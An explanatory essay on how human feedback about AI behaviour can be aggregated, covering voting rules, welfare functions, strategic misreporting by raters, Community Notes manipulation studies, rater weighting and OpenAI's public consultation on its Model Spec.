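For questions with right answers, researchers have tested alternatives to majority voting by asking an AI model the same question many times and treating its answers as votes. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026), from the MIT Media Lab, tests a method that lets the votes influence one another. The researchers collected 128 answers to each question from a small language model and divided them into 16 groups of eight, with each group acting as one voter. A group kept most of its vote for its own choice if its answers mostly agreed, but passed on more of it if they varied. That share went to groups with similar reasoning, which could pass it on again.

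Suppose that k voters choose the leading answer A and m choose B, with n voters in all. Let r be the ratio of the vote that each side passes on to the vote it keeps, and λ the fraction of the passed-on vote that crosses to the other side. If all the voters on a side behave alike, B overturns A's majority exactly when

n × (r_A × λ_A − r_B × λ_B) > k − m.

In an example with ten voters, six favour A and four favour B, and half of the votes each side passes on go to the other side. If A's voters keep 60% of their votes, r_A is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. If B's voters keep 80%, r_B is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The left-hand side is then 10 × (0.33 − 0.125) = 2.08, which just exceeds A's lead of 2, so B wins. If both sides kept the same share, A would win.

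On about 12,000 exam questions, delegation was right 42.2% of the time and majority voting 40.7%. Where the vote was not lopsided, delegation was right and the majority wrong on 366 questions, and the reverse was true on 185. Some of this gain comes from ties, which the researchers counted as wrong for the majority, although breaking them at random would have got some right.

The formula also cannot determine which side is correct. On one engineering question, the model was more consistent in its wrong answers than in its right ones, so delegation favoured the wrong answer. Human raters can also be confidently wrong, and a question of values may have no right answer.

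*Beyond Majority*, a thesis from the same lab, reports mixed results. In one study, the effect of delegation depended on the AI model. In another, delegation mostly matched majority voting on questions with one right option, but scored 1.9 to 6.3 points higher on questions with several, on a measure that penalises both wrong selections and missed ones. The thesis also covers a system that rewrites policy proposals to win broader agreement. In a survey of real people, 58.1% agreed with a rewritten proposal, but the survey did not include the original wording, so the figure doesn't show whether rewriting helped.

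Another way to choose among AI answers is to maximise a reward model's score. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) found that choosing the highest-scoring answer often did worse than majority voting on competition mathematics, although it helped when the original answers were poor. A model trained to read all the candidate answers and write a final one did three to seven points better than majority voting. An optimised measure can therefore do worse than a vote count if its scores are less reliable than the votes.

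### Comparisons on feedback about AI

Few published comparisons use human feedback about AI behaviour, change only how it is combined, and then ask people about the outcome. CoVal's validation, for example, checked its scores against people's rankings but not against a vote-based alternative.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) tested several ways of combining groups' preferences when training language models. On a ranking task, the best method used rewards based on Borda's count and achieved an average alignment score of 0.61. Models trained on the population's average preferences scored between 0.31 and 0.50. Some of the gap may exist because those models learned by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, rather than by reinforcement learning. Borda's count is also a voting rule, so the result is little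 evidence against voting.

*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that, with a nearly unlimited annotation budget, a method combining two voting rules, Borda's and Copeland's, ranked responses better than one that compared random pairs. On a tight budget, a method that searches for informative pairs did better. The paper still uses the Bradley–Terry model for the final scores, so it applies voting and optimisation one after the other.

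Chooi and colleagues compared their veto-based voting rule for finding common ground with a GPT model asked to choose among statements. In some versions, the model also received the voters' rankings or descriptions of the voters. The voting rule did better, but the voters were simulated, and the test measured how well a choice withstands vetoes, which the rule is designed to ensure.

Other studies show that the method matters, but not which method is best. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites an experiment in which the handling of disagreement and the rating scale both changed how a trained model behaved. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) uses a hate-speech dataset with three annotators per post. Its results suggest that models trained on majority labels become overconfident about posts that divide annotators. The paper hypothesises that this extends to reward models. It also warns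 that the dissenting annotator in a two-to-one split may be applying a different standard or may have misread the post.

### From fact-checks to chatbots

The Community Notes results are most relevant to chatbot answers about disputed facts, where a developer can also measure whether people hold fewer false beliefs afterwards. Questions such as whether a chatbot should be blunt or gentle have no equivalent measure. A test would have to rely on people's satisfaction or acceptance, and someone would have to decide how much each group's satisfaction counts.

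The amount of data differs too. Community Notes leaves out notes with fewer than five ratings and people who have rated fewer than ten notes. After this filtering, Wojcik and colleagues had an average of 18 ratings per note and 38 per rater. MultiPref has four annotators for each pair of responses, so every pair would fall below the five-rating minimum. A developer who wants to copy the method would have to collect more ratings of each response, and so could cover fewer responses on the same budget.

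Paid annotators also have less reason to change their behaviour than contributors to Community Notes, who rate over many months, see which notes succeed and gain privileges by anticipating the outcome. An annotator who judges 20 prompts in one sitting gets no such feedback and may never learn how the developer combines the answers. Even if bridging caused the fall in alignment, a similar fall may therefore not occur in a one-off survey.

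Community Notes uses its scores to choose among notes that people have written, and it publishes the chosen notes unchanged. A reward model also has to score responses that nobody has rated, so a method that chooses well from a list could still be a poor target for training.

The closest parallel in AI is choosing written principles for a constitution. As with notes, people write the candidates, many participants vote on the same text, and the developer can leave out any that fail. The parallel is imperfect because a chatbot has to respond even on subjects where no principle passes.

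## How far each method can be manipulated or misled

A method that works well with sincere raters may give a different result when some exaggerate. In the ten-person example, B wins on the mean rating by 7.4 to 6.0. If three of the six people who prefer A rate B at 0 instead of 7, B's mean falls to 5.3 and A wins. A majority vote stays at six to four for A, because those three people already vote for A and cannot vote more strongly.

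Dasgupta and Maskin (2020) point out in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule* that a voter who honestly grades two candidates 8 and 7 has a reason to report 10 and 1. The other side can do the same. If the four people who prefer B now raise its rating from 8 to 10, B's mean recovers to 6.1 and B wins again. If all ten exaggerate as much as they can, A averages 6.0 and B 4.0, which reproduces the six-to-four vote. The mean therefore improves on a vote only if enough people rate honestly.

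Under the minimum and the product, one person can veto a response, sincerely or not. If one of the six rates B at 0, A and B both score 0 and C wins, even though everybody actually prefers B to C.

Rankings limit exaggeration but don't prevent it. B leads A by 14 Borda points to 12, but if three of the six move B to last place, B drops to 11 and A wins. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model has the same weakness, since it produces the same ranking as Borda's count when raters compare every pair equally often. Other rules that award points by rank may be easier to manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a finding by the mathematician Donald Saari that, of all such rules, Borda's count gives small groups the fewest opportunities to manipulate the result.

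### Why voting rules are not exempt

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a limit on rules with at least three possible winners. If such a rule accepts every possible ranking and always picks a single winner without using chance, then either the same person's favourite always wins, or somebody can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

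Raters can also manipulate the Schulze rule by misreporting their rankings. Among the 23 raters in the earlier example, the rule elects Y by overruling the narrowest majority, the 12 raters who prefer X to Y. Two of the raters rank the options Z, Y, X. If both report Z, X, Y instead, the majority for X over Y grows to 14. The narrowest majority is then the 13 raters who prefer Y to Z, so the rule overrules them and elects Z, the two raters' first choice.

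The theorem shows that such opportunities exist but doesn't show that they are common. To use one, the two raters would have to know roughly how everyone else had voted. A paid annotator working alone on a few prompts would have almost no way to find this out, but an organised group with access to past ballots might.

Majority voting is harder to manipulate when people's rankings can never form a majority cycle, for instance because people differ only on a scale from blunt to gentle. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that majority rule is then strategyproof in a very large electorate, even against coalitions. They also prove that any strategyproof rule that almost always produces a clear winner must ignore how strongly people feel. A developer who wants to use strength of feeling therefore has to accept that people will have some incentive to exaggerate it.

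Another option is to choose one rater at random and have the chatbot give that rater's favourite response. Nobody gains by lying, because a ballot matters only when it alone decides the result. In the ten-person example, this lottery gives A 60% of the time and has an expected mean rating of 6.56, compared with 7.4 for always giving B.

### What honesty costs in training

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who misreport to influence the trained system. One of their examples has two raters and two responses, P and Q, with two features, which can be called detail and warmth. P has 0.5 of each, while Q has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. The first rater values only detail and the second only warmth.

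| Utility | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| First rater, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| First rater, pretending to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Second rater | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Total if the first rater pretends | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The first rater gains 0.25 by lying to get Q instead of P, while the second loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one lying rater can, in the worst case, destroy almost all the welfare that an existing method would achieve. They also show that MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group, is not strategyproof.

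Requiring complete honesty can also reduce welfare. With k raters, any strategyproof method can achieve only 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof builds on Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem. A strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed responses, and either can be terrible for nearly everyone else. Results can be much better than the worst case, however. In the ten-person example, the random choice of rater described above achieves 89% of the best welfare.

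Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise in three steps:

1. Estimate separately how much each rater values each feature, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median value for each feature across raters.
3. Choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

A rater who already values a feature more than the median can't move the median by exaggerating how much they value it. Estimation errors leave some incentive to lie, but the most a rater can gain is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater, so quadrupling n halves the maximum gain.

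The method needs a lot of data from each person. A CoVal participant who ranked four responses to each of 20 prompts supplied 120 pairwise comparisons. A reward model with 4,096 features would have 34 times as many weights to estimate for that person as there are comparisons, so the guarantee would mean little. The method also assumes that the developer can adjust each feature independently, but a chatbot can hardly make an answer more detailed without making it longer.

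Medians also discard some information about how strongly people sincerely feel. In the ten-person example, A's median rating is 10 and B's is 7. B's median stays at 7 even if three people dishonestly rate it 0. But A wins even when everybody is honest, and the four people who rate A at 0 get no extra weight for their strong objection.

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) instead adjusts raters' weights over time based on how accurate their feedback proves. The paper proves that this keeps raters truthful while the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The method suits long-running projects whose answers can be checked.

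### Coordinated ratings on Community Notes

Bridging makes crude vote-stuffing harder, because a large group from one side can't publish a note alone. But the system infers people's sides from their ratings, which people control. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Stanford and X's Community Notes team, examined whether a coordinated group could fake agreement between opposing sides. The study ran simulations on X's public data, which covered 1.85 million notes and 127 million ratings, and did not touch the live system.

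Researchers found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the publication threshold, and up to 31.6% of all notes below the threshold. This did not work for any note that scored low enough to count as "not helpful". They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. The formula fits a line through the ratings and takes the score from one point on that line. An unusual rating can tilt the line so that it is higher at that point.

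These figures apply to the core formula alone. X adds several defences:

- It looks for accounts that rate together suspiciously often, and may discard their ratings.
- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters.
- It requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side.
- It recalculates scores from ratings that it requested from contributors, and blocks a note if the new score differs too much from the original.

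X introduced the last of these as a result of the study. People can choose which notes to rate when they volunteer ratings, but not when the system asks them for one. If the system asks 1% of contributors about each note, a group needs about 100 times as many accounts to have the same influence. Selvam and colleagues did not measure how many of the vulnerable notes would get past all the defences together.

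A group may also want to block notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's open-source code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes. X filters out raters who often disagree with the eventual outcomes, and this worked while dishonest raters were rare. Once about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, they shifted the outcomes enough that the filter no longer removed them, and no helpful notes were published. A chatbot developer who used such a score to choose rules would face a similar risk.

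*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) proposes a rule with a provable safety margin against hostile ratings. The rule publishes a note if the evidence from its raters is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for a set number of notes that X has already published. The note must still pass after one maximally hostile rating is added. When Laprevotte replayed 857,256 notes, the rule published 75.4% of the notes that X had published and 35,945 others. The margin covers only one extra rating by default, and it does not protect against false support.

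### Errors with honest raters

A formula can also mislead even when nobody lies. In Truong and colleagues' simulations with honest raters and realistic numbers of ratings, the system consistently left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished. That share passed 80% when some raters were much more lenient than others. In a smaller test where everybody rated every note, it was 1.3%. Missing votes probably explain much of the difference, though how much the notes varied in helpfulness also differed between the tests.

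The penalty on note scores causes another error. Laprevotte shows that, with the other estimates held fixed, X's formula gives

score = total surplus / (number of ratings + 8.97),

where a rating's surplus is how far it exceeds the prediction from that rater's habits and viewpoint. A note with 20 ratings and a total surplus of 11.6 scores just over 0.400, enough to pass the threshold. If another person supports it with a surplus of 0.2, the score falls to 11.8/29.97, or 0.394, and the note fails. The extra support counts against the note because it is weaker than the threshold requires of an average rating.

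A more basic error is to assume that people disagree along only one dimension. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the Community Notes model to 212.9 million ratings, giving each person two positions instead of one. The first ran roughly from political left to right. They interpret the second, which is largely independent of politics, as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets.

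Adding a dimension always improves the fit to existing data, so the researchers tested the models on held-back ratings from a later data release. The typical prediction error was 0.309 with one dimension and 0.290 with two, but a third reduced it by less than 0.001. In another test, they learned raters' positions from eight topics and used them to predict ratings on two others, COVID and Ukraine. The second dimension improved these predictions more than the first did, so it doesn't just reflect a note's topic. Its meaning is less certain, because the researchers never asked raters about their trust in institutions, and part of the division may be regional or linguistic.

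Suppose the two divisions cut across each other and create four equal groups. Everyone who trusts institutions finds note V helpful, and everyone else finds it unhelpful. All four groups find note W "somewhat helpful", which counts as 0.5.

| | Note V | Note W |
|---|---|---|
| Left, trusting | 1 | 0.5 |
| Left, distrustful | 0 | 0.5 |
| Right, trusting | 1 | 0.5 |
| Right, distrustful | 0 | 0.5 |
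| One-dimensional model: score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One-dimensional model: political lean | 0 | 0 |
| Two-dimensional model: score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two-dimensional model: political lean | 0 | 0 |
| Two-dimensional model: lean on trust | 0.5 | 0 |

A model with only a political dimension can't distinguish V, which splits people sharply, from W, which nobody feels strongly about. If these were proposed rules for a chatbot, the developer might improve W by rewriting it, but would have to decide whose view should prevail on V. When the groups are unequal, the score itself can be wrong, as in the earlier example of younger and older people.

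The real data show a similar pattern. Among notes that hardly divided raters politically and had at least 100 ratings, X published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second dimension and 11.7% of those that divided them most. The one-dimensional model recorded the most divisive group as unpopular, with little political lean. Adding a second dimension would not by itself get these notes published, because their scores stay low in the two-dimensional model. Some may also be worse notes. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should publish them. Requiring agreement across both divisions would be stricter than the current rule, and requiring it across either one would be more permissive.

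### What an outside observer could detect

| Method | Checks for insincere ratings | Checks for a wrong model | Data the observer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Recount the ballots and look for duplicate voters | Look for cycles and test other lists of options | Ballots and the agenda |
| Mean or other welfare function | See whether medians give a different winner | Change the zero point or the scale | Every person's ratings |
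| Shared fitted score | Refit without each rater in turn | Predict held-back choices and look for reversed unanimous preferences | Choices linked to raters, and the code |
| Bridging score | Look for accounts that rate together | Add a dimension and predict held-back ratings | Rating histories and the code |

None of these checks can prove that someone lied. Four people in the original example sincerely rate A at 0, and their ballots look exactly like exaggerated ones. People with similar views also tend to rate alike, so a search for coordination may flag honest raters. Before using a method, a developer can search for lies that would benefit a rater, but An and Du warn that a weak search makes a method seem safer than it is.

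A recount is the easiest check, but it can miss manipulation by the organiser. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example with three voters and four candidates in which a series of honest majority votes elects one candidate even though all three voters prefer another. A recount would find no error, because the problem is visible only in the order of the votes.

Outsiders can study Community Notes in such detail because X publishes its code and ratings. This openness also helps manipulators prepare, and Selvam and colleagues say X could not make that preparation much harder without giving up some transparency. Outsiders can also lose access to the data. Andreou and Sirivianos found 212.9 million usable ratings in the public release of 14 June 2026 but only 55.7 million in the 5 July release. X keeps only the latest release online, so nobody can now download the data needed to repeat their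 full analysis.

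## Who decides the raters, the weights and the objective

Outsiders who can check every step of a calculation may still object to who took part, how much each person's feedback counted, or what the calculation was meant to achieve. These objections are about legitimacy, which is whether people who dislike a result have good reason to accept it.

Majority voting has an advantage here because almost everyone understands it. If 600 of 1,000 people choose a rule for a chatbot, the other 400 can see that they were outvoted without having to trust a statistician. OpenAI warned in its 2025 study that a process with many automated parts may lack legitimacy because people find those parts harder to interpret.

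Defenders of explicit objectives reply that a formula's value judgments are written down, while some of those in a majority vote are left unstated, such as the assumption that strength of feeling doesn't matter. Somebody also chose the question, the options and the 1,000 people. Bachmann and colleagues add that choosing a training objective can settle trade-offs between accuracy, safety, fairness and cost, so the public has an interest in the objective as well as the answers that go into it.

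The reply is correct about voting, but it also applies to formulas. A developer can publish its full welfare function without explaining how it found its raters.

### The same approvals, three different winners

Suppose 400 people vote on three proposed rules for a chatbot, F, G and H. Twenty of them belong to a language group that makes up 20% of the population but 5% of the sample, perhaps because the survey was in English. The last three columns show overall approval when the group gets 5% of the total weight (its share of the sample), 20% (its share of the population) or 50% (as much as everyone else combined).

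| Rule | Approval among the other 380 | Approval among the 20 | Sample share (5%) | Population share (20%) | Equal weight (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 80% | 20% | **77%** | 68% | 50% |
| G | 75% | 55% | 74% | **71%** | 65% |
| H | 60% | 75% | 61% | 63% | **68%** |

Each column has a different winner, even though the votes are the same. F wins if the group's weight is below 12.5%, G wins if it is between 12.5% and about 43%, and H wins if it is higher. A developer who counts every ballot equally gives the group a weight of 5%, probably without meaning to.

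Weighting by population share is the usual choice for describing a population, but it makes the result depend heavily on a few people. Each of the 20 now counts as much as 4.75 of the others. If three of the 11 who approved of G had rejected it, F and G would tie. Equal group weights increase this dependence, because each of the 20 then counts as much as 19 of the others. Equal weights are easiest to defend when the groups are parties to a dispute and neither should win just by being larger.

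The developer also has to decide which traits to weight by. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 chatbots, and adjusted the overall ranking to match census data. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral chatbot came first among Americans under 35, fifth among Americans aged 55 and over, and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. A survey that balanced political parties but recruited mostly young people would have missed the age differences, which were the largest. A developer cannot weight by every trait at once because, as Wu and Bodhwani point out, finer subgroups have fewer respondents.

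Weights also can't correct for something the developer didn't measure. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where visitors compare chatbots, and calls the resulting ranking indicative because the visitors choose to take part and bring their own prompts. If visitors of every age like AI more than other people their age do, weighting by age won't correct for that.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes a way to test how much the sample matters. The method draws people at random from one group, uses their preferences to choose a chatbot, and measures how well that chatbot suits people outside the sample. A developer could repeat this for several groups before deciding where to spend its recruitment budget.

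### Three candidates for "the public"

To use population weights, a developer must know which population it wants to represent. In *Who is the public?*, written after a workshop at UC Berkeley, Dai (2026) considers three candidates: users, recruited participants, and anyone who wants to file a report.

Records of chatbot conversations, or users' posts about them, show how people use chatbots in ordinary life, but they rarely show why someone asked a question or what happened afterwards. They also leave out people who don't use the chatbot, even though political messages it writes can affect many of them.

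Researchers can ask recruited participants whatever they want, but the setting is more artificial. Dai also questions who signs up. A typical academic study pays up to $10 an hour, below the minimum wage in 30 American states, and the workshop's participants were unsure how that affects who takes part. Dai still thinks polls are useful for judging the general mood. One speaker presented results in which AI experts and users of Anthropic's Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. Given this gap, choosing users rather than the general population as raters could determine the result on some questions.

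The third approach relies on voluntary reports. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose letting anyone who interacts with a particular AI system report a problem, and combining the reports over time. People can then raise problems that no survey designer thought to ask about. However, satisfied people have little reason to write in. If each person in the ten-person example reported any response they would rate below 3, C would get six reports, A four and B none, so B would look best. But as with approval ballots, a dull response that all ten people rate at 3 would do just as well as B. Reports are therefore better for finding faults than for choosing among responses that have none.

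### Whether the rule changes what people accept

In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2025) tested how voting rules affect choices and attitudes. They asked 114 Americans how an AI model should describe a clip from a 2020 presidential debate. Participants discussed the question with a chatbot and then in groups, and voted on four options using a platform called Inclusive.AI.

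The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two voting methods, in which people divided tokens among the options. Under weighted voting, each token was one vote. Under quadratic voting, the number of votes for an option was the square root of the tokens spent on it, so four tokens gave two votes. Within each method, either everyone had the same number of tokens or a fifth of the participants held 80% of them. In the unequal version, each favoured person had 16 times as many tokens as each of the others, but only four times as many votes under quadratic voting if everyone split their tokens in the same proportions. This would cut the favoured fifth's share of all votes from 80% to 50%.

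| Method and voting power | Keep the current model | More specific facts | Add user feedback | Analyse emotions | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 8% | 43% | 15% | 26% | 3.89 |
| Quadratic, unequal | 12% | 33% | 22% | 31% | 4.17 |
| Weighted, equal | 12% | 39% | 19% | 29% | 3.96 |
| Weighted, unequal | 14% | 40% | 19% | 24% | 3.93 |

The percentages are the average share of tokens that people gave each option. The options rank in the same order in every row, with more specific facts first. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the voting method significantly influences outcomes, but these figures are weak evidence for that. Each row covers only 27 to 30 people, so chance could explain the differences. The averages also count everyone equally, so they show what people wanted before the rule gave some of them more power. About half the participants were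 Democrats and 22% were Republicans. The Republicans seemed less keen on more facts, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The evidence that rules affect attitudes is stronger. Equal voting power raised people's ratings of political equality by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Equal power and quadratic voting each made people more confident that the distribution of votes wouldn't produce an unexpected result. But overall satisfaction hardly varied, and it was highest in one of the groups with unequal power. People can apparently notice that a process is unequal and still be content with it, so satisfaction is a poor test of fairness. Some participants doubted that developers would act on the vote, and Sharma and colleagues recommend government guidelines and audits to make sure they do.

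A larger experiment examined whether people need to take part in person. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 Americans to help divide AI safety budgets among competing priorities. Everyone tried three processes in random order:

- In direct discussion, the person debated with four AI agents playing invented people, while another AI drafted the budget.
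- With a pluralistic agent, an AI interviewed the person and then took their place in the debate.
- With a single AI, one model interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone, using four invented interviews as well.

Most people preferred to take part themselves. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the agents and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The remaining difference in fairness between the agents and direct discussion was not statistically significant. The 68% comes from a standard questionnaire that people filled in after each process. The figure was about 58% when people compared the three processes side by side at the end, and only about 40% in ratings taken during the processes.

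Even direct discussion involved only one human, so the study can't show whether agents are a good substitute for a meeting of real people. Participants split evenly when asked to imagine that comparison. The study also didn't compare voting with optimisation. An AI writer turned each debate into a budget with no stated rule for weighting the speakers.

Giving each person one agent doesn't give them equal influence. In 5,947 simulated debates, the final budget was closer to a person's wishes if their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated its demands in numbers or spoke later. The AI model behind the agent also mattered. People liked being represented more when their agents were less cooperative, which gives everyone a reason to ask for a stubborn agent. Four in five participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation. This unequal influence is harder to see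 than an unequal number of tokens. Anthis and colleagues suggest speaking budgets as a remedy but have not tested them.

### What OpenAI adopted and declined

The choice of raters and weights matters little if the developer ignores the result. In its 2025 study, OpenAI published some of its refusals to act on the results. People agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked responses by the company's existing rules. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. People disagreed mostly about the limits of speech, including political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

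One of the changes OpenAI adopted was to clarify its rule on political persuasion. The old wording allowed "general" persuasive content that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new wording allows content for a broad or unspecified audience, under the same condition, and adds that this applies whatever the topic, politician or party. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the Model Spec released on 12 September 2025 included several improvements based on public input.

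OpenAI did not adopt two popular requests. Many participants wanted the chatbot to write political content tailored to particular audiences, and OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individualised political targeting. A large share also wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its own intentions but needed more research and product work first.

These reasons should be judged differently. Tailored persuasion affects the people who receive it, and participants had judged single responses without considering what would happen if millions of people used the feature. A developer can reasonably consider harms its survey didn't ask about, but it could also have explained the risk to participants and asked again. The stated reason for postponing erotica was that safeguards weren't ready, so outsiders can later ask whether they exist.

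The 80% figure is weak evidence of how much authority the public has, because a developer gives up nothing by following people who agree with it. That authority can be tested only when the two disagree, and here the company decided every disagreement. It also said that it was less likely to adopt changes to higher-level rules in the Model Spec, which override those below them. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) notes that the final decision remained with the provider. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents collective alignment as a way to help "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaviour is shaped. "Consultation" seems more accurate than "control", because the company chose the prompts, drafted the changes and could reject any of them.

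Consultation still has some force if the developer publishes what people asked for and why it refused. Bachmann and colleagues argue that the public should also decide how much weight each group gets, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers, so that developers can't set aside the public's input by citing technical reasons. Someone would still have to choose the council, and a vote can't determine who is eligible to take part in that same vote. More modestly, the developer could announce before the survey which questions it will decide itself, and accept the result on the rest.

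### Keeping several signals

Some critics object to combining people's feedback into any single measure, however fairly the developer chooses the raters and weights. If six people want A and four want B, both a majority vote and an average discard the fact that the group disagrees. A search for consensus can hide disagreement too. When Anthis and colleagues first had agents write policies in ordinary prose, the simulated people were so easily satisfied that every debate ended at the earliest possible round. Persistent disagreement appeared only when the agents had to divide a fixed budget.

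*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping several weighted reward models. For every pair of responses, the weighted share of models that rank one response higher should equal the share of annotators who prefer it. In the ten-person example, two reward models reproduce all three splits exactly. One ranks the responses A, B, C and has a weight of 60%, and the other ranks them B, C, A and has a weight of 40%. This gives 60% for A over B, 60% for A over C and 100% for B over C. The best single ranking, A, B, C, implies unanimous preferences on all three pairs and has an average squared error of 0.107.

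The method doesn't need to know who gave which answer, which protects privacy but also means that the reward models may not correspond to real groups. For example, people may split evenly on every pair of three responses because half rank them X, Y, Z and half Z, Y, X, or because half rank them Y, X, Z and half Z, X, Y. The researchers prove that finding a perfect set of reward models is computationally intractable in general, but that a small set can come close, with the number of models proportional to 1/ε for an average squared error of ε. In practice they add one model at a time, training each on the error that remains.

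A developer can use such a set to show users a range of answers, combine the answers into one, follow whichever reward model fits a user's stated preferences, or pick a reward model at random according to the weights. In the ten-person example, picking a reward model at random gives answer A 60% of the time and B 40%, the same as the earlier method of picking one rater at random. If the ten raters are also the users, a user picked at random has a 48% chance of getting the answer they like less.

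Letting users choose a reward model avoids that problem if the set includes one that suits them. Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove outliers, which are reward models that disagree with annotators much more often than the best available one. If annotators split six to four, the minority's reward model disagrees with a random annotator on 40% of pairs and the majority's on 27%, so the developer would probably keep both. If they split nine to one, the figures are 60% and 7%, and the developer will remove the minority's model unless it tolerates nine times the lowest rate of disagreement. This may be sensible if the minority wants something dangerous, but the same cut-off would remove the model of a minority with harmless tastes.

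Predicting each person's preferences separately may not help minorities much either. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that such methods work better for annotators who agree with others, and that having more of a person's annotations brought no significant benefit. The number of signals is also a choice. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) proposes replacing one global ranking of chatbots with a small portfolio of rankings. To reach 95% coverage, its algorithm needed one ranking at the loosest thresholds and four or five at stricter ones.

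The main objection to keeping several signals and letting users choose is that somebody must still set the defaults. OpenAI accepts that no single default will satisfy everyone and is considering several, but it also observes that defaults are powerful. A user who never opens the settings gets whatever the developer chose. Some rules also have to apply to everyone. For example, a user who wants tailored political persuasion can't decide for other people whether they should be targeted with it. Offering a choice makes sense for tone or length, which mostly affect the user. The developer then needs a collective decision only on which options to offer and which one new users get.
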